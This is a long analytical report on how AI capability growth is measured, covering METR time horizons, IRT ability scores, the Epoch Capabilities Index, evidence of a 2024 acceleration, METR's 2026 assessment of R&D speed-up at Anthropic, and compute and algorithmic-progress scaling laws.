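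The difference comes from the logarithm. If every human time is too short by a factor of two, every log t is too low by 0.69, and so is every log h. The line on the chart moves down by that amount and keeps its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that stronger people attempted METR's harder tasks, but could not test this. Suppose these people were of average speed on one-minute tasks but twice as fast as average on ten-hour tasks. METR would count 9.2 doublings between a one-minute and a ten-hour horizon, where timings from average professionals would give 10.2. The doubling time would then be 187 days instead of 207.

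Kwa and colleagues found a much larger effect of this kind when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs and feature requests. Both trends were exponential, but the horizons of 2024 models doubled every 143 days on their own tasks and about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified.

The likely cause is a difference in what "human time" means. The times for SWE-bench Verified are estimates of how long the work would take an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's people came to each task without such preparation. Kwa and colleagues found that the SWE-bench estimates were especially low, compared with their own timings, for the easiest tasks. That lowers the horizons of weak models more than those of strong ones, and so steepens the trend. In symbols, if one kind of human time is a power of the other,

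log t₂ = k · log t₁ + constant

then a horizon in the second unit grows k times as fast on a logarithmic axis, and its doubling time is k times shorter. Here k would be about 2. The underlying ability is the same in both cases, and it rises in a straight line in both. (The tasks in the two benchmarks also differ, so the choice of unit may not account for the whole gap.)

People who know a codebase can finish tasks in it much faster than people who don't. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software issues to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A task that took a contractor two hours could therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* accordingly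 treats horizons as benchmark-specific summaries that depend on the choice of human baseline and the family of tasks, and treats the logistic curve used to estimate them as a convenience.

A doubling time is well defined only if we specify the kind of task and the kind of person. The claim that some horizon grows exponentially is more robust than any particular estimate of its growth rate.

### Testing human time against difficulty

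In *BRIDGE*, Liu and colleagues tested the assumption in METR's equation that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. They fitted the two-parameter model to results on METR's 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, counting an AI model as successful on a METR task if it passed at least half of its attempts. They had results for only 51% of the possible pairs of model and task, but that appears to have been enough, since the difficulties estimated from half of those results correlated at 0.97 with the original estimates.

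Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line to METR's tasks and found that each additional unit of difficulty went with 2.26 times as much human time. They then took the best model in each two-month window and used the line to find the human time for a task whose difficulty equalled the model's ability. This horizon doubled about every six months. It therefore grew about fourfold a year, which corresponds to a rise in ability of about 1.7 units a year.

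Given the discriminations that Liu and colleagues estimated, a gain of 1.7 units a year would raise success rates much more on some tasks than on others. On a METR task with a discrimination of 3.92, the log-odds of success would rise by 6.7 in a year, enough to take a model from 3% success to 97%. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, with a discrimination of 1.10, the same gain would take a model from 28% to 72%.

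The figure for METR's tasks looks inconsistent with METR's own equation, according to which a doubling of the horizon adds only about 0.6 to the log-odds. On Liu and colleagues' scale the same doubling adds 3.3. The two numbers describe different things. Liu and colleagues' figure applies to one task, while METR's applies to a task picked at random from all those of a given length. Such tasks vary widely in difficulty. As ability rises, each one goes from near-certain failure to near-certain success quite abruptly, but they do so at different times, and the average over all of them climbs slowly. (Counting a model as simply successful or unsuccessful on each task also makes the curves in *BRIDGE* steeper.)

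Nguyen and Fithian found direct evidence of these abrupt changes in METR's data. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, each with the chance of success given by METR's equation, about 60% of model-task pairs should show all successes or all failures. The actual share is 83%. Most of the uncertainty in METR's success rates is therefore about which tasks a model can do, rather than whether it will succeed on the next try.

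Liu and colleagues also tested their conversion from difficulty to time outside METR's tasks, on SWE-bench Verified, which sorts its 500 problems into four bands by how long they take a human, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. The predicted times rose with each band. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did worse when they estimated the times from task descriptions, because their estimates bunched together and separated the longer bands poorly.

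A stricter check used Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges with recorded times for the first solution by human competitors. The predictions accounted for 45% of the variation, and 92.3% of them fell within a factor of two of the recorded time. These figures could both hold if most tasks in the check took people similar times, since a factor of two would then be a generous margin. Liu and colleagues reasonably left out every task that no model had solved, because a task with no successes gives no usable estimate of difficulty. The check therefore excludes tasks beyond the reach of current models, which matter most for the future of the trend.

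Liu and colleagues describe their six-month doubling time as independent validation of METR's result, but it is only partly independent. *BRIDGE* estimates ability and difficulty from passes and failures alone, many of them from other benchmarks, and then uses METR's timings to convert to hours. If METR's times for long tasks were systematically too short, the horizons in *BRIDGE* would be too short as well.

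### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The straight line in *BRIDGE* has an R² of 0.81, but a straight line can account for most of the variation over a wide range even if it is badly wrong over part of it. METR's tasks range from about a second to 30 hours, which is nearly 17 doublings, and the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found covers about four of them. It showed up because they fitted a curve that could bend anywhere as long as it never went down.

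To test whether the flexible curve was only fitting noise more closely, they divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted their statistical models to four groups at a time, and predicted the results on the fifth. The flexible curve did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these the new horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The two methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest models.

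The flat stretch changes what a tenfold rise in the horizon means. As an illustration, suppose that difficulty rises by 1 unit for every tenfold increase in human time, except between 3 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only 0.2. Let ability rise by exactly 1 unit a year:

| Horizon goes from | to | Rise in ability needed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 seconds | 3 minutes | 1 | 12 months |
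| 3 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.2 | 2.4 months |
| 30 minutes | 5 hours | 1 | 12 months |

Ability grows linearly throughout, but the horizon rises sharply in the middle. Horizons could also stall while ability kept rising at the same rate, if difficulty rose unusually steeply over some range of long tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian show the effect in METR's data by plotting each model's chance of success on tasks of several fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. A model with a 15-minute horizon and one with a 4-minute horizon differ only slightly at every task length, although their horizons are almost two doublings apart. The gap is much smaller than between models separated by a similar ratio elsewhere on the chart, so the nearly fourfold difference in horizon overstates the improvement.

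METR's published chart has no such leap because METR does not let the curve bend and estimates each model's position from its results on all the tasks, most of which lie outside the flat stretch. That is why METR's horizons for frontier models closely match Nguyen and Fithian's rescaled ability scores (R² = 0.996 on a logarithmic axis).

If METR's values track ability as closely as Nguyen and Fithian found, the faster growth since 2024 came from a faster rise in ability itself and not from the flat stretch, even though the best models' horizons were between 4 and 40 minutes for most of that year. METR's own data since 2019 therefore do not give a single straight line in ability, though they are compatible with a straight line on either side of a bend.

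## Ability scores over time and how straight the line is

METR's time horizons come from one suite of mostly software tasks, so the 2024 bend could be specific to software or to that suite. Ability scores fitted to many benchmarks cover a much wider range of tasks, including mathematics, science questions, images, story-writing and computer use. A bend at the same point in those scores would suggest a change in the models themselves.

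### The frontier line in the Rosetta Stone data

Ho and colleagues took their 1,324 scores from Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results. Epoch AI produced some of these scores in its own tests, under uniform conditions, and gathered the rest from outside sources that test models in different ways. Ho and colleagues excluded models with results on fewer than four benchmarks. Like the ECI's, their fit does not use release dates or training compute, so a steady rise in ability over time would come from the benchmark scores themselves.

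Ability rose at a roughly steady rate. From 2023 onwards, it rose by 0.55 units a year at the frontier (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's gain is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ten strongest models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another, or a little over four months' progress.

The choice of benchmarks makes little difference to the slope. Ho and colleagues refitted the scores 100 times, each time leaving out a random share of the benchmarks, and got a median slope of 0.54 with a 95% range of 0.43 to 0.64. They also tested whether developers tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise. Abilities fitted to benchmarks that a major developer had reported were 0.12 units higher than abilities fitted to the others, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks produced a difference that large about a fifth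 of the time, so it may be chance. A constant boost from tuning would raise the line without changing its slope. Progress would look faster than it was only if the effect of tuning grew from year to year, and a single comparison on benchmarks from 2024 onwards cannot rule that out.

The starting date matters more. The slope of 0.55 leaves out the sparse results from before 2023. When Ho and colleagues put them back, about 100 scores in all, the slope fell to 0.42, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46 that barely overlaps the interval for 0.55. A straight line would have about the same slope whichever year it began, so the drop is a sign that the line bends.

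Ho and colleagues put less trust in the early scores, because few older models were tested on the same benchmarks as newer ones. Ability rose by about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by about 1.0 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although many users found the earlier jump more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that one reason is the number of notable models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o and o3.

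### From ability to task length

A unit of ability has no obvious meaning, so Ho and colleagues looked for a conversion into task length. They took the models for which METR had published a horizon, picked about 60% of them at random, and fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the horizon. The remaining models served as a check. The result was

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

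where C is the model's ability. The R² was 0.85. Single benchmarks mostly did worse at predicting horizons: the median R² among the 18 with enough data was 0.62, and SWE-bench Verified was worse than useless, even though it consists of software tasks like METR's. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models.

Putting some of the published abilities into the formula gives:

| Model | Ability | Converted horizon | METR's horizon |
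|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 40 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 1 hour 48 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes, or 3 hours on the larger suite |

The match is less impressive than it looks, because the formula was probably fitted to data that included some of these models, and because both measures rose over the same years.

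The conversion turns a slope in ability into a doubling time. A rise of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by

exp(3.69 × 0.55) = exp(2.03) ≈ 7.6

in a year, and the horizon then doubles every 12 × 0.693 / 2.03 = 4.1 months. Ho and colleagues give about 4 months in a footnote and about 5 in their main text. Five months would fit a slope of 0.45, the bottom of their confidence interval, while the top of the interval gives 3.4 months. The slower slope of 0.42 gives 5.4. None of these figures allows for error in the 3.69, which the doubling time depends on just as much.

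### A break in the spring of 2024

To test whether the frontier line is straight, Ho and colleagues fitted two lines joined at a break. The best-fitting break was in April 2024. Ability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterward, 1.95 times as fast. By the conversion above, the horizon's doubling time fell from 6.4 months to 3.3. The single slope of 0.55 is roughly an average of the two, so it describes neither period well.

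Two joined lines will nearly always fit noisy data better than one, so Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with a known rate of progress. In a typical run, they simulated 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years, tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and doubled the rate of progress from 2027. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two or three months. Detection time depended much more on the noise than on the size of the change. Increasing the noise eightfold, from half to four times the moderate level, made detection take about four times as long.

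The method was much worse at recognising a straight line. When the artificial abilities rose at a constant rate throughout, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would multiply the odds of an acceleration by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. That would raise a 50% probability of acceleration to 72%. The historical ratio of 1.95 fell just short of Ho and colleagues' threshold of 2, so strictly speaking their method did not detect an acceleration.

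The case for a break is stronger than that one test suggests, because other data also show an acceleration at about the same time. With the pre-2023 scores included, the method found that growth sped up by a factor of about 1.7 in mid-2024. The doubling time of METR's horizons fell that year from about seven months to about four, a factor of 1.75. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth accelerated by 90% for the ECI in April 2024 and by 40% for METR's horizons in October 2024. These estimates all place an acceleration in 2024 but differ on its size. They also draw on many of the same models, so each adds less evidence than a new experiment would.

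### Eight curves and four measures

A bend is only one way for a line to fail to be straight. Ability might instead have been accelerating gradually all along, which would have very different consequences for the next few years. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight possible shapes, where y is the score and t the time since the first model in the data:

| Curve | Formula | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
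| Single line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | a single line, or two joined at a break | constant on each side |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c · ln t) | grows, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | grows by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | grows at a pace that depends on p |
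| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | grows by a fixed factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | grows without limit as t approaches t₀ |

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and OpenAI's o1 was an early example. The study fitted each curve to four measures. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's horizon. The third was a single ability score calculated from several mathematics benchmarks with the two-parameter IRT model. The fourth was a similar score for the second version of WeirdML, the benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

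A curve with more adjustable parameters can fit past data more closely without predicting new data any better. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves on data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far later scores fell from the curve. It then added one more model and repeated both steps, continuing until no models were left. Its main measure, chosen in advance, was the typical error over the following six months.

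The reasoning split predicted best on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level than the others and then improved two to three times as fast. The single line did clearly worse, but several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the split on at least one measure, so the study could not establish a precise growth rate or rule out a smooth acceleration.

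The success of the split supports a modified version of the straight line, in which ability rises at a steady rate while developers' methods stay roughly the same and at a different rate after those methods change. But the split relies on hindsight, since nobody in early 2024 could have fitted a line to reasoning models that did not yet exist. Epoch AI also warns that the "reasoning" label covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers made much heavier use of reinforcement learning and let models use more computation on each answer, and the data cannot separate the effects of these changes.

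WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line predicting it best and no sign of acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions, which would fit the worry that the speed-up is largest on the kind of work developers train for. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, which may be too short to reveal a bend. Because only one of the four measures followed a straight line, the evidence for either explanation is weak.

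### The Epoch Capabilities Index to autumn 2026

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit equals about 24 points. The slopes on either side of the break, 0.352 and 0.689 units a year, therefore convert to roughly 8 and 16 ECI points a year.

Epoch AI's own figures are close to that. Using data up to December 2025, it found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and about half as fast before that. Using data up to September 2026, it found a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, so the slope has stayed nearly the same for two years. The scores of some well-known releases show how steady the rise has been. Epoch AI scored the last of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026.

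| Model | Released | ECI | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 19 |

The last column uses exact release dates and scores from slightly different editions of the index. It is a poor guide to short-term changes. For example, Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro's score an interval of 151.5 to 158.4. A score at the bottom of that interval would put progress since GPT-5 at 5 points a year, and a score at the top would put it at 30. The apparent jump to 19 in the last row is no more reliable.

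The first row's rate of 3 points a year is far below the 8 points a year that a fitted line gives for the period before April 2024, probably because GPT-4 was well ahead of the trend when it came out. Measuring from an unusually strong model makes the growth that follows look slow. A fitted line uses all the frontier models, so it is less sensitive to any one of them.

Index points also convert roughly into task length. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. METR's latest doubling time is somewhat shorter, at 3.6 months. Either the models have gained more on METR's kind of task than on benchmarks in general, or a doubling now takes closer to 4 points than 5, or the difference is noise.

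Epoch AI regards the slope as meaningless because the unit is arbitrary, but treats a change in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress. That requires a one-point gain at 125 to represent the same increase in capability as a one-point gain at 160.

### How record-setting and release dates shape the line

Some frontier models set their records partly by luck. If Gemini 3 Pro's interval is a 90% interval, it suggests a typical error of about 2 points. If several equally able models come out in the same season, each with an error of that size, the highest score will exceed their true ability by an average of 1.1 points among two models, 2.3 among five and 3.1 among ten.

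A constant excess would not change the slope, because it would raise the whole line equally. But if the number of strong models per season grew from two to ten over two years, the excess would grow by 2 points, adding about 1 point a year to the measured slope, which is small compared with a slope of 14. A lucky record is also harder for later models to beat, so a slightly stronger model with an unlucky score is left out of the trend.

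The timing of releases can have a larger effect. Imagine a laboratory whose internal ability rises by exactly 12 points a year. It releases a model at the start of each of the first two years, then one every month in the third. On each day, an observer records the best score available to the public:

| | Average internal ability | Average best public score |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 18 | 12 |
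| Year 3 | 30 | 29.5 |

Internal ability rises by 12 points each year. The public average rises by 12 points one year and by 17.5 the next, because monthly releases let the public see progress almost as soon as it happens. An observer would report that progress had sped up by nearly half, although only the release schedule had changed. Conversely, if a laboratory starts holding back its best models, the public line flattens while the internal one continues as before.

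Epoch AI allowed for this in its April 2026 study by preparing the data in four ways. The first included only record-setting models, as usual. The second included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The third carried the best score forward day by day, as in the example above. The fourth drew straight lines between successive records, which removes the artificial steps. The broad conclusions were the same in all four. The 2024 acceleration is therefore unlikely to result from how models were selected or when they were released, although none of the four versions could include unreleased models.

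### METR's report on Anthropic

METR gained access to such models in the second half of 2026. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff examined internal data at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is about how much AI is speeding up the company's own research and development.

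The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central result that Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR, drawing partly on evidence it could not publish, judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

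The earlier period begins at about the time of the 2024 break, so a doubling since October 2025 would be a second break.

The public ECI has no second bend of that size. If the frontier had sped up from 15 to 28 points a year in late 2025, it would have risen from Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154 to about 176 by early September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, which is 9 points lower and implies a rate of about 16 points a year. Starting from the bottom of Gemini 3 Pro's interval would raise that rate only to about 20.

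The two results could both be right, since they concern different models and different tests. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, explains that Anthropic's index includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Whichever company is ahead sets the ECI frontier, while a single company's progress can speed up because it is catching up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

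The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the data. According to Bot Mutiny, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times across METR's alternative analyses, and 1.1 would mean almost no change. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty within the main analysis, so it understates the overall uncertainty.

Unreleased models account for part of the increase. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's technical report on an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR attributes its higher figure to the newer internal models. The Indian Express lists three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026 and appear in the report as Models 2, 3 and 4. Such models are hard to date because they have no launch date. If a chart plots older models by launch date, plotting new ones by the end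 of training moves them to the left and makes the line steeper. Moving the last point of a one-year stretch two months earlier would make the slope 20% too high.

METR gives two further reasons for caution, according to Infobae. The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. The growth rate from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would make the later acceleration look larger. For example, if Anthropic's normal pace were 25% higher than its measured pace in those years, the acceleration would be 1.5 times instead of 1.9.

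Outsiders can check this only to a limited extent. The terms of the assessment allowed Anthropic to remove non-public information, and its stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and he promised a separate analysis by the company. METR took no payment and could disclose how much of its case rested on the redacted material, but readers must still take that material on trust.

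The evidence on what caused the acceleration is weaker still. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because making employees faster does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

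Some of the increase could also come from a single jump. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors) that the public models alone are consistent with a step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the internal models are evidence against this because they continue the faster rise.

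In a short record, a one-time jump is hard to tell apart from a steeper slope. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year, except for one extra jump of 5 points halfway through the latest year. A line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year would have a slope of 17.5 points a year, or 1.75 times the old rate, which is within METR's interval. If another year passed without a jump, a line fitted to both years would have a slope of 12.8, or only about 1.3 times the old rate.

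## Training compute and why ability might rise steadily

A straight line through past scores is easier to trust if we know what produces it. The usual candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the most compute-intensive models have used about five times more compute each year. If ability rises with the logarithm of compute, this exponential growth would produce a steady rise in ability. That logarithmic relationship is much harder to establish than the growth in compute, which is fairly easy to document.

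### Compute and prediction error

Language models start their training by predicting text. Their error on this task, the cross-entropy loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word or word fragment that came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that, if a developer divides compute well between a larger network and more data,

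loss = (constant / compute)^0.050

This power law held over eight orders of magnitude, with each tenfold increase in compute lowering the loss by 11%. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) later found almost the same exponent, 1/20. The law is purely empirical, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the reason for it as still unclear. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten before the loss reached zero.

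Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger network. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) concluded, after training more than 400 models, that network size and data should grow in equal proportion. The paper's model Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a smaller network and four times the data. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than 7 points above Gopher. Ability therefore depends on the training method as well as the amount of compute.

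A power law in loss also only approximates the logarithmic rule that would make ability rise in a straight line. If compute grows fivefold a year, the loss falls by 7.7% a year, so each drop is smaller than the last. If the log-odds of success on a task rose in proportion to the fall in loss, each year's gain would be 7.7% smaller than the one before, and after five years the annual gain would have shrunk by a third. Two or three years of noisy data would not be enough to distinguish this from a straight line.

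### From prediction error to success on tasks

The loss measures only how much probability a model gives to the correct text. Success on a multiple-choice question also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 10% and its only tempting wrong answer 5%. A larger model gives the correct answer 20%, so its loss on that answer is lower, but it gives the wrong answer 30%. The odds of the correct answer against the wrong one fall from 2 to 0.67, and the larger model gets the question wrong.

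*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on individual questions follow training compute, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer rose closely with compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When the correct answer was compared with the wrong choices, that share dropped to about 40%, and marking each answer only as right or wrong weakened the relation further. These results are for single questions, and averages over many questions are steadier. Even so, a scaling law for the loss does not provide one for the log-odds of success, so researchers have to look for that law in task results.

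### Benchmark scores against log compute

Finnveden and, in 2024, David Owen did this by fitting curves to benchmark results directly. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, write the S-shaped version of their approach as

log-odds of error = β · log(compute) + α

where β is negative if more compute helps. This is the power law that the argument from exponential inputs requires. Owen found benchmark performance moderately predictable from compute, as Ho and colleagues summarise his results.

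Developers use different methods, so models trained with equal compute can differ widely in ability. Ruan and colleagues therefore compared models within families, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, whose members share a training recipe. They collected benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families and condensed them into a few components. The first component, a weighted average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. For each family with known compute, it rose linearly with log compute (R² above 0.9). The families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability.

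The fits are less decisive than the R² suggests. Open model families usually come in only three to five sizes, and a straight line fits almost any steady rise through so few points. The component also averages raw scores, which cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep rising linearly with log compute, whereas an ability score in log-odds could.

Later work supports the choice of a single main component. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on a much larger collection of models and found that only the first component clearly rose with compute, whereas Ruan and colleagues had seen similar trends in the smaller components.

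### Splitting the slope between compute and algorithms

Ho and colleagues applied the logarithmic rule to their own ability scores. Their equation is

C = k · log F + b

where C is a model's ability, F its training compute and k the gain in ability for each unit of log compute. The remaining term, b, represents the quality of the methods: a higher b means more ability from the same compute.

Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but not in methods. There was enough data for three families from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168. At that value, doubling the compute adds 0.12 units of ability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, ten times the compute multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05 units, which would have required about 500 times the compute if methods had not changed.

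With k fixed, Ho and colleagues calculated b for each model as C − k · log F. Among frontier models it rose by 0.297 a year. (They left out distilled models, which learn partly by imitating a larger model.) If b rises by 0.297, log F can fall by 0.297/0.168 without any loss of ability, so the compute needed for a given ability falls each year by a factor of

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

By the same numbers, compute that grows fivefold a year raises the frontier's ability by 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 units a year, and better methods add another 0.30. The total is 0.57 units a year, very close to the observed slope of 0.55.

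This match may look like a successful prediction, but it is accounting. Because b is whatever remains after subtracting the part due to compute, adding that part back must return roughly the slope that Ho and colleagues started with. The value of k hardly matters, as their results for the separate families show:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain from compute (k × ln 5) | Yearly gain from methods (rise in b) | Total | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
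|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 5× (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 4× (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 20× (7 to 50) |

The total stays almost the same while compute's share ranges from a third to more than half. Independent confirmation would need a measure of method quality that does not come from ability scores.

The split helps narrow down the cause of the 2024 bend, when the frontier slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. If k and the growth rate of compute stayed the same, compute contributed 0.27 units a year in both periods, so the contribution of methods rose about fivefold, from 0.08 to 0.42. To produce the bend by itself, compute growth would have had to jump from fivefold to nearly fortyfold a year.

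A steady rise in b also needs an explanation, and one possible explanation has the same form as the one for compute. If total research effort grows exponentially, and each doubling lowers the compute needed by the same factor, then b rises in a straight line. Historically, large improvements look less regular. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer. The rebalancing of network size and data that led to Chinchilla accounts for most of the rest. If a few rare changes bring most of the progress, b will look smooth only over long periods or when many smaller changes occur between them.

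### How uncertain algorithmic progress is

The estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year has a range of 1 to 50, and other estimates do not narrow it much. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from all models at once, they got 0.22, which implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of only 2.7 to 3.5 a year. That k is probably too high, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so k includes some of the benefit of the methods. A regression that estimated k together with a steady yearly improvement in methods gave a factor of 20. A direct search for later models that matched an earlier level of ability with less compute gave factors from 2 to 400, depending on the level. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments can restrain advanced AI, cites published estimates of 3 to 60.

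The range is so wide partly because the calculation divides by k and then exponentiates. The uncertainty is smaller when measured in ability. Ho and colleagues estimate a yearly gain of 0.1 to 0.5 units at fixed compute. Within that range, better methods could still account for anywhere from a small part of the frontier's slope to nearly all of it.

Comparisons between individual models can mislead badly. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and used about a fifth of its training compute for similar performance. The two companies had different methods at the same time, and Ho and colleagues point out that it would be careless to treat the difference as a month's progress and infer an improvement of 5¹² times a year. With a k of 0.168, the fivefold difference in compute is worth 0.27 units. GPT-5 also scored 0.14 units higher, so its b was 0.41 units above Grok 4's, which is equal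 to well over a year's progress in methods.

### Tests of the logarithmic form in 2026

Zhang and colleagues estimated the score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of compute for pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. They used thousands of open models that various developers had trained further after pre-training. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve in log compute to the 98th percentile of scores. They fitted each curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next.

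On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The curve for MATH Lvl 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, kept moving up. The S-curve's average calibration error across all six benchmarks was 2.2%, compared with 3.6% for a constant that ignored compute. A more flexible curve had a slightly higher error on new models than the S-curve, at 2.4%, which is good evidence for the S-shape within the range of the data. Zhang and colleagues limited these comparisons to amounts of compute that both periods covered, so they tested whether the relation lasts over time but not whether it extends to larger training runs.

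An S-curve in log compute is also not always a straight line in log-odds. Zhang and colleagues let the curve level off below 100%, and as scores approach such a ceiling, their log-odds level off too.

The four stable curves are hard to reconcile with a rapidly rising b. If better methods cut the compute needed sixfold every year, models with equal compute should keep exceeding the old limits. Over three months the expected change is modest, equivalent to about 1.6 times the compute. But Zhang and colleagues tested another 2,400 models released up to March 2026, and the old curves still lay above the best of them on most benchmarks, with mathematics again the main exception. Recent progress in methods may therefore have been concentrated in mathematics and similar reasoning. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean toward those subjects, which would make b rise faster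 than it does for AI tasks in general.

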